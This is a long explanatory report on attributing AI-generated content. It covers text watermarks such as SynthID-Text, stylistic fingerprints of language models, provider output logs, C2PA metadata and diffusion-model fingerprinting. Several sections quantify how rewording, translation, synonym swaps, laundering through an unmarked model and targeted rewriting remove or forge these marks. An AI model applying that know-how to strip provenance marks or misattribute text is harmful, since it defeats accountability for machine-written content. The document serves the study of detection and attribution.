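Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text, partly because the EU's AI Act requires marking. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists all of Anthropic's current models as marked, although some older ones may not carry the mark reliably in every configuration. The mark identifies Claude, not the customer or the conversation. A positive result also does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

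### Looking for the mark without the key

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined how much an outsider can learn about Claude's mark from its answers alone.

The method relies on the key and the preceding tokens determining which words the watermark favours. The auditor asks the model to copy a sentence that ends in certain digits and then to choose one of four words. If the favoured word changes with the digits in the same way across many different sentences, a watermark may be the cause. This test worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. None of the ten initial versions of the test detected anything on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as marked.

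One possible reason is a safeguard against repetitive loops in SynthID-Text. The software leaves a token unmarked if the same four tokens have already preceded a marked choice. When Desyatirikov changed the open model so that the prompt counted as earlier text, the copied digits turned off the watermark in the text the auditor was examining. It is unknown whether Claude works this way.

In a redesigned test, the probability of Fable's preferred word varied by 0.57 between contexts, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, and an unmarked open model varied by 0.59. Desyatirikov therefore called the planned test inconclusive. Anthropic later marked those two Claude models, and one of them then showed a similar shift without any refusals, which makes a watermark the more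 likely explanation.

Someone who wants to remove the mark also can't check whether a text still carries it. Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, so they can't test successive versions as easily as they could with the public SynthID site for images. But rewording doesn't need this feedback, because it doesn't target a particular pattern.

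### Random changes to words

Replacing words at random looks like the obvious counterpart of HidePrint's noise. In the green-list scheme, each replacement can affect two tokens, because the new word has its own colour and also determines the lists for the next one. If a share r of the words changes at random, the excess of green tokens shrinks to about

(1 − r)² of its original size

Halving the excess in the 200-token example requires changing 29% of the words, or 58 words. SynthID-Text is more fragile because each score depends on five tokens, the chosen one and the four before it. The exponent is therefore 5, and changing 13% of the words halves the evidence (own calculation, treating tokens as words).

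Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated a worst case for an attack on a watermarked text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green. An attacker who knows the green and red lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 tokens red, which still leaves a z-score of 6.3. An attacker who makes the same number of changes without knowing the lists turns only about 200 tokens red, which leaves a z-score of about 19 (own calculation).

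The damage to the text is much greater than the damage to a radio signal, because no decoder restores the original words. Readers can correct an obvious typing error, but they cannot tell from the sentence that "ten milligrams" has become "two milligrams".

Careful synonyms do less harm than random words, but the risk grows with each replacement. If each synonym had a 1 in 20 chance of changing the meaning, 58 of them would leave it intact only 5% of the time (own calculation). In *VOW* (2026), a study of watermarks whose detection outsiders can verify, synonym replacement also reduced detection far less than rewording did.

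### Rewording

Rewording is a closer counterpart to radio noise because it changes details the reader doesn't need. A model that rewords a text chooses between words such as "grey" and "overcast" without the watermark key. Its new words land on the green list no more often than chance, so only the stretches it copies keep the watermark. Two adjacent copied words are enough to preserve some evidence in the green-list scheme, but SynthID-Text with its usual settings requires a copied stretch of at least five tokens (author's inference).

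*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) introduces and tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The team trained three secretly chosen experts to favor a designated set of "green" words, which built the watermark into the model's weights. The watermark lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

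*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) includes SynthID-Text in its comparison. *AliMark* (2026) includes the green-list scheme in its comparison, which uses 12-sentence texts from a small model. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detectors found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Source | Before rewording | After rewording |
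|---|---|---|---|
| WoE, in the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite | te Lintelo and colleagues | 91.6% | 57.0% |
| WoE, in the model OLMoE | te Lintelo and colleagues | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| SynthID-Text | *Dual Semantic Embeddings* | 99.9% | 35.1% |
| Green list | *AliMark* | 100% | 0–0.2% |

Rewording may have left a faint trace of the green-list watermark, since the AUROC was between 56% and 63% and guessing would give 50%. The detection rate alone suggests complete removal, because the detector flagged less than 1% of the reworded texts and is set to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

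Other tests also show detection falling, but by different amounts. *SAMark* (2026) found that detection of SynthID-Text dropped from about 99% to between 25% and 59% under most of the changes tried. *VOW* reported that none of the schemes it tested remained reliably detectable after rewording.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports the highest removal rate for SynthID-Text, with 58 of 59 detected texts losing their mark after rewording. But the detector had found only about 20% of the marked texts before rewording, so many of the 59 may have been barely above the threshold. The result is better evidence of that detector's weakness in court than of the effect of rewording in general, especially as the detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts.

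As with images, reading an identifier is harder than detecting a mark. Janas and colleagues designed their 24-bit watermark for short texts such as reviews. Their decoder can shift the recovered bits until they fit an entry in the secret codebook, which helps with deletions and light rewording. It is less reliable after insertions or heavier rewriting.

A noise-aware verifier has less signal to detect here than in the radio experiments, because rewording replaces the watermarked word choices. Retraining the verifier cannot recover them, though a better detector might look for short copied passages instead of averaging over the whole text (own inference).

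The provider can instead mark the meaning of whole sentences, which rewording preserves, as *SAMark* and similar schemes do. Their software converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, divides the possible meanings into accepted and rejected regions, and has the model regenerate the sentence until it falls into an accepted region. In its developers' own test, SAMark survived rewording much better than SynthID-Text. The drawback is that the key now influences what the model writes about as well as its wording (own inference).

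### What a similarity score measures

In the experiment by te Lintelo and colleagues, reworded texts had an average BERTScore similarity of 0.63 to the originals. BERTScore uses a neural network to match each token with the most similar one in the other text, then combines the similarities of the matched pairs. The researchers rescaled it so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13, so the reworded texts stayed much closer to the originals than new answers would have.

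Even a perfect rewording would score below 1, because its words differ, so the score doesn't mean that 63% of the content survived. A text can also score high and be unusable, because a missing "not" changes only one token out of several hundred and hardly moves the average (own inference).

The average similarity is also a problem because some reworded texts probably stayed very close to the original and kept the mark, while others strayed further and lost it. Judging masking requires the similarity of the texts that escaped detection, but te Lintelo and colleagues give only the average for all texts. The forensic study partly avoids this problem because it discarded rewordings with a similarity below 0.75 before counting the surviving marks.

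Neither approach tests usefulness directly. A direct test could have readers answer the same questions from both versions of a news report, or try to carry out both versions of a set of instructions.

### Longer texts and several texts

The z score grows with the square root of the text's length as long as some excess of green tokens remains. For the earlier example, in which 75% of tokens are green before rewording, the table gives the length at which the average z score reaches 4 and about half of such texts would be detected (own calculation).

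| Share of the excess left | Green tokens | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 64 tokens |
| 50% | 62.5% | 256 tokens |
| 25% | 56.25% | 1,024 tokens |
| 10% | 52.5% | 6,400 tokens |
| 0% | 50% | No length is enough |

Even in unaltered texts, detection depends on length if the verifier can tolerate very few false accusations. *TTMark* (2026) found that, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector identified standard SynthID-Text marks in only 50.3% of 200-token texts. With a modified version that marks pairs of tokens, detection rose to 73.2% at 200 tokens and 97.7% at 400. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) found that longer texts improved detection for every scheme tested, especially those that distort the wording least.

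However, the benefit can level off. *DHMark* (2026) describes a watermark that anyone can check with a public key, and tests it on texts of up to 3,000 tokens after various edits. At 500 tokens, the mark survived random deletions in 80% of texts. On average, it survived the edits in 99.6% of cases at 1,000 tokens but 95.9% at 3,000. *DHMark* attributes this to the tendency of long model outputs to repeat themselves, so that extra tokens add little new evidence. *VOW* reports a more extreme case, in which detection of one watermark after rewording peaked in short texts and approached zero as the detector used more tokens.

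A verifier can also pool several texts by the same author. *Dual Semantic Embeddings* reports that, after rewording, SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 35.1% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 56.9% at 5%. Both figures are consistent with an average score slightly less than two standard deviations above that of unmarked text. Pooling four such texts would double that gap, and the verifier would detect the mark in about nine groups out of ten at a false-positive rate of 1% (own calculation, assuming independent texts and normally distributed scores).

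Translation replaces nearly every token, so hardly any of the marked sequences survive for the detector to pool. When the marked texts were translated into German or French, the same detector found only 1.6% and 1.9% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 5% at a rate of 5%, which is close to what it would flag in unmarked text.

### Translation, summaries and code

Anthropic expects a translation that Claude itself produces to carry Claude's watermark, because Claude chooses every word. But the original text dictates most of the content, which leaves few good word choices at each step.

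Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) tested the green-list scheme on several such tasks in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*. The table shows how often their detector found the mark and how often it flagged human-written text. For the first three tasks, the false-positive rates are estimates from the published precision (own calculation, assuming equal numbers of marked and human texts).

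| Task | Marked texts found | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Translating one sentence | 37% | About 27% |
| Summarising an article | 30% | About 5% |
| Writing a short program | 31% | About 4% |
| Translating 8 to 10 sentences | 11% | 1% |
| Continuing a news text freely | 92% | 1% |

For single translated sentences, the test was hardly better than guessing. Short length explains part of this, but the test also did badly on longer translations. The models were small and several years old. Detection may be even worse with newer ones because, according to Dathathri and colleagues, more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word.

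In code, a wrong token can break the program. The green list lowered the share of programs that passed their tests from 33.8% to 15.0%. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) reports that a strong bias disturbs tokens that the syntax requires, while a weak one leaves too little evidence of the watermark. *SWaRL* (2026) also found that token-level watermarks could be detected well in code but made the code work noticeably less often.

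A provider can limit the damage by marking only uncertain tokens. In tests by Le and colleagues, 33.2% of programs still passed with one such method, and the detector found 62% of them. SynthID-Text does something similar automatically, because its tournament can't affect the choice when every candidate is the same word. Anthropic therefore expects Claude's code to contain less of the mark than its prose, and comments to have more room for it than commands.

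Le and colleagues propose SeqMark, which marks whole sentences instead of tokens. Good translations of one sentence mean nearly the same thing, so under earlier meaning-level watermarks they tend to fall into the same region, and either all of them are acceptable or none are. SeqMark first has the model write many good versions and then divides the space between them. It detected the mark in 86% of programs and 77% of translated sentences without much loss of quality. But the published precision implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the human-written texts (own calculation, with the same assumption), far too many for a detection to justify an accusation. Given 8 to 10 sentences, it detected every marked translation at a false-positive rate of 1%.

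The trade-off is that SeqMark is less resistant to rewording. It separates sentences with nearly the same meaning, so a reworded sentence can land in a different region. However, Le and colleagues found in a first test that rewording translations often made them worse.

### Could the masker have used an unmarked model?

For routine texts, removing a watermark by rewording generally matters little, because anyone able to rewrite a text completely could have written it with an unmarked model in the first place. A person who wants a hundred fake restaurant reviews can use an openly available model, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to enforce watermarks on models that people run themselves.

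The argument is weaker when a text is valuable for its content. Finding a flaw in a contract takes more skill than rewording an explanation of it, so someone could have a strong, watermarked model do the analysis and a weaker, unwatermarked one reword it. The result would lack the watermark but contain analysis that the weaker model could not have produced alone.

The rewording experiments leave it unclear how well this works in practice. In the test by te Lintelo and colleagues, the rewriting model had about seven billion parameters and used them all for every token. The two marked models used only 1.3 and 2.4 billion per token, so a weak model was not rewording the work of a much stronger one. A better test would have a strong marked model solve difficult problems and a weaker model reword the solutions, then compare the accuracy of the reworded solutions with that of the weaker model's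 own attempts. If the reworded solutions were clearly more accurate and the mark was gone, the argument would fail for that kind of text (own inference).

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but considers it arguable whether the text is then still AI-generated. That doubt is reasonable if a person has rethought and rewritten every sentence, but less convincing if a second model did the rewriting, because the text is still machine-written and only its source is harder to identify. A teacher may also care more about who developed the argument than about who chose the words.

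If the second model also watermarks its output, rewriting replaces one watermark with another. Text written by another company's model and reworded by Claude would carry Claude's watermark, and so would a person's own essay after Claude translated it. The detector would correctly show that Claude had processed the text, but an investigator who treated this as proof of authorship would name the wrong source, even though nobody had tried to forge anything.

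## Stylistic signatures of language models

A text without a watermark can still reveal which model wrote it, because models differ in their wording, their formatting and what they include in an answer. Unlike watermarks that use a secret key to choose tokens, these fingerprints involve no secret, so anyone who can collect a model's outputs can learn them.

### How a classifier learns a model's style

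The verifier sends the same prompts to every candidate model, labels each answer with its source and trains a classifier on the result. A simple classifier counts words and pairs of words, and gives each one a weight for every model. For a new text, it adds up the weights and picks the model with the highest total. Each clue can be weak because the classifier combines many of them. If each of ten phrases is 1.5 times as common in one model's answers as in another's, a text that contains all ten is about 58 times as likely to come from the first model as from the second (own calculation, assuming independent phrases).

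Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers per model and tested them on the other 1,000. A classifier that used counts of words and word pairs identified the right model for 85.5% of the test answers. ChatGPT's answers often contained "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude's often contained "according to" and "based on". The researchers achieved the 97.1% reported earlier by fine-tuning a neural network that had already learned to represent text as numbers. This network was right about half the time when given only the first token of an answer.

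The method also works on smaller models. It correctly identified which of four open chat models wrote 96.3% of answers, and 87.3% of texts from the same models before chat training, compared with 25% for random guessing. Chat training may strengthen the fingerprint, although the two groups also received different prompts.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, again compared with 25% for guessing. But even models trained on identical data can develop different styles through chance events in training, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026). The ten copies of one image generator that differed only in their random seed showed the same effect.

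Changing how randomly a model picks its words does little to hide which model wrote a text, because the model's style stays much the same. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five randomness settings had produced an answer, it was right only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### What remains when the wording changes

Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways to find out which features identify the model. They trained a new classifier for each alteration, so the results show how much identifying information was left, not how well a classifier trained only on unaltered answers would perform. The table gives the accuracy for the five chat models.

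| Change to the answers | Accuracy | What the classifier could still use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | Everything |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | Words in their original order |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | Which words occur, and how often |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | Little more than letter frequencies |
| All text replaced, formatting kept | 73.1% | Headings, lists, bold type and similar |
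| Paraphrased | 91.4% | Content, structure and some wording |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | Content and structure |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | The main points and their emphasis |

Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify the model, and word order adds little. But vocabulary isn't essential, since accuracy stays above 90% after a translation into Chinese replaces practically all of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an answer also helps identify the model. Formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy, and a paraphrase or translation can keep the original headings and lists, so formatting may explain part of the result (own inference).

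In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could still identify which model wrote an answer after the answer was paraphrased and its formatting removed. They compared eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, on 799 prompts. The classifier, which combined formatting, grammar, vocabulary and meaning, identified 81.4% of the unaltered answers and 71.9% of the paraphrased ones. When the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and some words at the beginning and end of the paraphrases, accuracy fell to 55.9%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the altered text still contained much of the fingerprint.

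These figures are lower than those of Sun and colleagues partly because there were more candidates and much less training data, about 640 answers per model (own calculation). Accuracy also depended on the length of the text. With only 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, it was between 22% and 27%, and it was higher for the last 50 words of an answer than for the first 50.

The clearest evidence that models tend to include different content comes from image captions. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described the same 10,000 images in response to three prompts. A classifier attributed 99.7% of the captions to the right model. When the researchers reduced the captions to keywords, which removes nearly all phrasing, accuracy was still 92.9%. Claude's captions often dealt with lighting, for example, and Gemini's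 with camera angle.

### From captions to images

The caption study also tested whether this style carries over into images. The researchers gave the captions to four image generators and trained a second classifier to recognise, from the generated image alone, which language model had written the caption. With the best generator, Flux-schnell, the classifier was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The same type of classifier told three collections of ordinary photographs apart with 76.7% accuracy, so it could detect differences between sets of images.

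Generating an image from a caption therefore removes most of the language model's fingerprint. The images did not reliably reproduce differences between captions in the level of detail, the emphasis on colour and texture, or the arrangement of objects. This may change as generators improve and follow captions more closely. The images also carry the image generator's own fingerprint, which this experiment did not examine.

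### Newer versions and unfamiliar prompts

Providers replace their models every few months, so a classifier is soon applied to text from versions it was not trained on. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected classifiers for five model families. They trained the classifiers on one version from each family, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with about 30,000 texts per family. All the texts were plain prose of roughly 90 to 220 words, so the classifiers could not rely on formatting.

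The method of Sun and colleagues identified the correct model family for 99.6% of new texts from the same versions, but for only 72.0% of texts from later versions, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Ordinary product updates, though not meant to hide anything, reduced accuracy more than paraphrasing did in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where the classifier could be retrained.

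Ko and colleagues reduced the loss with a different method. They adapted a language model separately to each family's texts, then calculated how probable every token of a new text was under each adaptation. They attributed the text to the family whose adaptation predicted it best, with a fixed limit on how much any single token could count. This raised accuracy on later versions to 84.3%. A verifier can also retrain on each new version, but only after its release.

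Changing the prompt reduced accuracy less. In one test, Ko and colleagues asked models for two unfamiliar kinds of text, patent abstracts and forum questions, and told them to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. Sun and colleagues' method still identified 95.0% of these texts, but its accuracy fell to 65.3% when the texts also came from later versions of the models. The role and the kind of text always changed together, so the experiment does not show the effect of the role alone.

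A model asked to imitate a particular writer does not fully lose its own style. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), the model Qwen 3 32B imitated 50 bloggers, in some cases after seeing samples of their posts. On a standard measure of writing style, other bloggers' posts were closer to the target blogger's writing than the imitations were. But the paper measured closeness to the blogger, and a poor imitation can still be hard to attribute to Qwen.

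The task makes a larger difference. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It identified 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, 87.8% of creative texts and 84.7% of explanations, but only 39.4% of texts that combined given sources and 35.9% of rewritten texts. A model has fewer choices when it works from an existing text, which also weakens watermarks in translations and summaries.

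Fingerprints also carry over only partly between languages. A classifier trained on English answers identified 39.0% of Chinese answers and 34.8% of Persian ones. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language did much better.

### When another model rewrites the text

Rewording, like HidePrint's noise, mostly changes details that the user doesn't need. Models also have habits of content, such as giving three examples where two would do, that many readers wouldn't miss. But a faithful paraphrase keeps all three examples, because removing one would change what the text says. The more faithful the paraphrase, the more of these habits it preserves (own inference).

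The rewriting model also adds its own stylistic patterns. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) measured this with texts by people and six language models. The researchers trained classifiers on the original texts and had ChatGPT and other systems paraphrase the test texts. After one paraphrase by ChatGPT, the best classifier's F1 score for identifying the original author fell from 0.77 to 0.33. The classifier attributed most of the paraphrased texts to ChatGPT. When the researchers counted ChatGPT as the correct author, the score fell by about 7% instead of 57%.

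A second and third paraphrase made little further difference, with scores of 0.31 and 0.29. Two older programs built only for paraphrasing also lowered the score, but the classifier's wrong answers were spread more evenly over the candidates. Neither program was a candidate, so the classifier could not have named either one.

These results seem to contradict those of Sun and colleagues, whose classifier still identified 91.4% of paraphrased texts. The main difference is probably how the classifiers were trained. Tripto and colleagues used classifiers that had not been trained on paraphrases, whereas Sun and colleagues trained theirs on texts that the same model had paraphrased. All the texts then shared the paraphraser's habits, so the classifier had to rely on what remained of the original model's style (own inference). Training on masked signals had also helped the verifier against HidePrint.

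A rewritten text can therefore contain evidence of both models. With current models, it is uncertain how much evidence of the second the text contains. The 2023 classifier usually named ChatGPT, but the one used by Modarres and colleagues identified the model behind a rewritten text, from eight candidates, only 35.9% of the time. No published experiment with current models seems to have measured both signatures in the same rewritten texts.

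### Texts that people and models wrote together

A text's ideas and wording may come from different sources, so *D2C-Routing* (2026) labels the source of each separately. A student's argument worded by a model gets a different label from a model's argument worded by a student, although both might get the same result from a single "AI score".

Models leave a weaker stylistic trace when they edit a text than when they write one. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared model-written and model-edited texts with human writing. Texts generated by eight models had a more varied vocabulary and less predictable wording than human texts across five kinds of writing. When a model edited human texts, their vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and their wording became more predictable. Measures of style distinguished the edited texts fairly well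 from generated ones, but much less well from unedited human ones.

When the roles are reversed, more of the model's style remains. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised a model's drafts to sound like their own writing. The revised drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' unaided writing. Each person's revised drafts also resembled other participants' revised drafts more than that person's unaided writing.

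Both studies measure how close a text is to AI writing in general. Ko and colleagues leave identifying the source of each part of a mixed text to future work, and researchers have largely not measured how often a classifier would identify the right model for such a text.

### Naming the wrong model

Sun and colleagues removed one model at a time from a classifier's fixed list of possible sources to see where it would attribute the missing model's answers. Without Grok on the list, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when each was left out.

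Training on another model's outputs can make a language model harder to identify by its style. Sun and colleagues trained two different open models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained two copies of a third model, each on the answers of a different model. A classifier distinguished these copies 98.9% of the time, so each copy had apparently taken on the style of the model that wrote its training answers.

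Ko and colleagues found strong resemblances among current models. Using a classifier trained to recognize only GPT, Claude and Gemini, they first tested six models that other developers had openly trained on the outputs of one of these families. The classifier assigned most texts from each model to the correct family. They then tested models that were not known to have been trained on another model's outputs.

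| Model | Family named most often | Share of its texts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT | 90.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude | 84.7% |

The resemblance does not prove that these models trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, but the cause hardly matters for attribution. Suppose an investigator has 500 texts from Claude and 500 from Kimi, and Kimi is not on the classifier's list of candidate models. Even if the classifier recognises every Claude text, about 46% of the texts it attributes to Claude come from Kimi (own calculation). Pooling texts from one account makes misattribution more likely, because the classifier attributes most of Kimi's texts to Claude.

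Allowing the answer "none of these" helps only if the text comes from a model whose style is clearly different from the candidates' styles. Ko and colleagues counted a text as unknown if none of the three adaptations predicted it better than the unadapted model did. By this test, 68% and 75% of the texts from two models with no reported link to the three families counted as unknown, but at most 0.4% of those from seven recent models did, including the four in the table.

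Adding the missing model to the list is more effective, because even closely related models can be partly told apart. Modarres and colleagues paired three models with smaller models derived from them, and a classifier distinguished the two models in each pair between 75% and 99.6% of the time. But investigators can only add models that they know exist and whose outputs they can obtain.

People can also deliberately cause a text to be attributed to the wrong model. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Classifiers attributed 85.9% of the original summaries correctly. After the summaries were rewritten to imitate a chosen different model, the classifiers attributed 60.8% of them to that model and failed to identify the true source of 85.7%. Forgery was therefore harder than removal,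 as with image fingerprints.

Success depended heavily on the target and the kind of text. Summaries of news articles passed as Claude's in 70% of cases, but summaries of scientific papers in only 5%. On automatic measures of faithfulness to their sources, the rewritten summaries scored about the same as those from ordinary rewriting methods or slightly lower, but no human readers checked them.

The rewriting left a trace of its own. When Yuan and colleagues added the open model Gemma to the list of possible sources, success on news summaries fell from about 70% to 41%, because the classifiers attributed many of the rewritten texts to Gemma. Adding Qwen instead had a similar effect, although the rewriting model belonged to the Gemma family, so the trace was more typical of open models in general than of the rewriting model in particular. Further training of the rewriting model largely removed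 this weakness. The researchers did not test classifiers retrained on rewritten texts, and such classifiers might recognise more of the forgeries.

People who write like models face a similar risk without having done anything. A classifier that can choose only among models attributes every human essay to one of them. Adding a "human" category helps, but the human texts that Ko and colleagues used come from collections that date to 2023 or earlier. Those texts provide little evidence about writers who have since picked up phrases from chatbots, or who learned formal English partly from them (own inference).

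*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people's own revisions changed the meaning of their essays much less than a model's edits did, and in more varied directions. If many people use models as editors, human writing could therefore become more uniform and more like the models' writing. No published study seems to report how often classifiers attribute unaided human writing to a particular model, so the likelihood that a person's essay would match a model's style by chance is unknown.

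## Attribution that does not depend on the signal in the output

Masking changes only the output, so it cannot affect evidence elsewhere. An investigator may find such evidence in the provider's records, in a signed statement attached to the file, or in the behaviour of the model itself. The records help only if the provider kept them, the statement only if nobody detached it, and the model's behaviour only if the model is still running.

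### Searching the provider's records

A provider can store everything its model writes and later compare a suspect text with those outputs. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this method, called *retrieval*, as a defense against rewording in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The provider converts each output into a list of numbers and stores the list. When somebody submits a suspect text, the provider converts it in the same way, finds the most similar entry and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An exact copy gets the highest possible score. A reworded copy scores lower but can still exceed the threshold because it makes the same points.

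Krishna and colleagues compared a search that matches texts by meaning with BM25, a standard method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. In a store of 9,000 outputs from three models, BM25 found 95.2% of GPT-2's answers after heavy rewording, and the search by meaning found 75.4%. Names and technical terms often survive a paraphrase, which probably explains the difference. A translation would replace most of the shared words, so BM25 would probably do much worse on translated text (own inference).

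The largest tests used 15 million stored outputs from each of two models, one trained on books and the other on Wikipedia. The table shows how many reworded texts BM25 found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Stored outputs | Book texts found | Wikipedia texts found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

A real store would be much larger. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a popular chatbot would add almost two billion outputs a year, and every extra entry is another chance for a false match. If each entry were equally likely to match a human text by accident, independently of the others, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts with 15 million entries would flag about 74% with two billion (own calculation). Many entries overlap, so the real increase would probably be smaller, but the provider would still need a stricter threshold and would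 therefore miss more reworded texts. A teacher could search fewer entries by limiting the search to the weeks in which students wrote an essay.

Short texts are also harder to find. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of reworded texts when it had only 20 words to search for, and its performance levelled off at about 50 words. Krishna and colleagues reworded each text only once. Repeated rewording might hide more texts, while losing more of their meaning.

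The theoretical limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived from the similarity of human and AI writing does not apply to retrieval, because it covers detectors that use only the text, and retrieval also uses the provider's records. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, its provider could still look up what it had written.

These experiments date from 2023. Probably only a provider has enough outputs for a test with billions of entries. The EU's code of practice has since listed logging as an optional addition to metadata and watermarks, according to *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026) by IPTC, a standards body for news media.

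The main obstacle is that an investigator needs every provider's cooperation, because each provider can search only its own outputs. If none of them finds a match, the text may still have come from an open model that somebody ran on their own computer, where nobody recorded the outputs.

The store is also a record of what millions of people asked for. Even if searches return only yes or no, a person could submit a guess at a colleague's resignation letter and learn from a match that somebody had asked the chatbot for one like it (own inference). Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, such as teachers, and limiting the number of searches. They also argue that detection could justify keeping outputs that a user wants deleted under European data protection law, but they are computer scientists and their argument has no legal authority.

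A match shows that the model produced a similar text, but not that the model wrote it first. Models sometimes repeat famous passages from their training data, and Krishna and colleagues recommend searching that data as well. More commonly, a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, and the store then contains a near-copy of the student's own work. Somebody could even paste a rival's article into a chatbot and have it repeat the text, so that a later search would falsely attribute the article to the model (own inference). The date of the entry helps only if the real author can prove the text is older.

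### Signed metadata

A provider can instead attach a statement of origin to the file and sign it. The C2PA standard, developed by the industry coalition of the same name, specifies how. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements for signed metadata.

The provider's software calculates a hash of the content, a short number that changes if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash into a record with a statement, such as that a certain model generated the picture, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to a company. The verifier then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record.

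To forge such a record, an attacker needs the company's private key, a wrongly issued certificate or a flaw in the cryptography. Small changes to the pixels can mislead a classifier, as the experiments with image fingerprints showed, but they cannot produce a valid signature. Adding noise changes the picture's hash, so the record no longer matches the picture. The verifier can then tell that the file changed after signing, but the record does not point to a wrong source.

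Removing the record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot does not keep it, and Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can also remove it. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold the record.

A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether a picture is AI-generated. Suppose that 20% of the pictures on a website come from AI models, that 90% of these have lost their records, and that the rest of the pictures are photographs that never had one. Among the pictures without a record, 18% are still AI-generated (own calculation).

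A valid signature proves who signed the statement, but the statement can be incomplete. Somebody could strip the record from a generated picture and then save the picture in an editing program that signs its output. The new record might list only a crop. A watermark in the pixels could survive this and contradict the record (own inference).

### Questioning the suspected model

A company that suspects a website is running a stolen copy of its image model can check by sending the website specially chosen prompts. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a test.

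A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt normally gives a different picture each time. For a few prompts, however, a model repeatedly produces nearly the same picture, often because it has memorised a training example. These prompts differ from model to model and look fairly ordinary. One was a shop's description of a curtain, including the fabric number.

The owner selects four such prompts in advance. The verifier sends each one to the suspect service four times, which gives 16 pictures. A neural network trained to recognise copied images measures how similar the four pictures for each prompt are, and the verifier averages the results over all four prompts. The test then calculates

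t = (average similarity − μ) ÷ (σ × √(1 + 1/N))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure for N ordinary prompts on the owner's model. Huang and colleagues used 50 ordinary prompts and declared a match if the p-value was below 0.0001. The average similarity must then be about four standard deviations above normal (own calculation).

The version that needs only ordinary prompts was tested on two models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Each set of prompts identified its own model and rejected the other, while an older method misidentified version 2.1 as version 1.4. Two correct rejections are far too few to establish a false-positive rate.

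A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some further support. They trained four small image models on the same data with different random seeds, and each set of prompts clearly fitted its own model best. But they showed the models 500 of the training pictures about ten times as often as the rest, which encouraged memorisation, so ordinary training might leave weaker differences.

The test also recognised three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and copies of both models with up to 30% of their weights removed. This helps owners identify modified copies of their models, but it also means a match may come from a derivative instead of the original.

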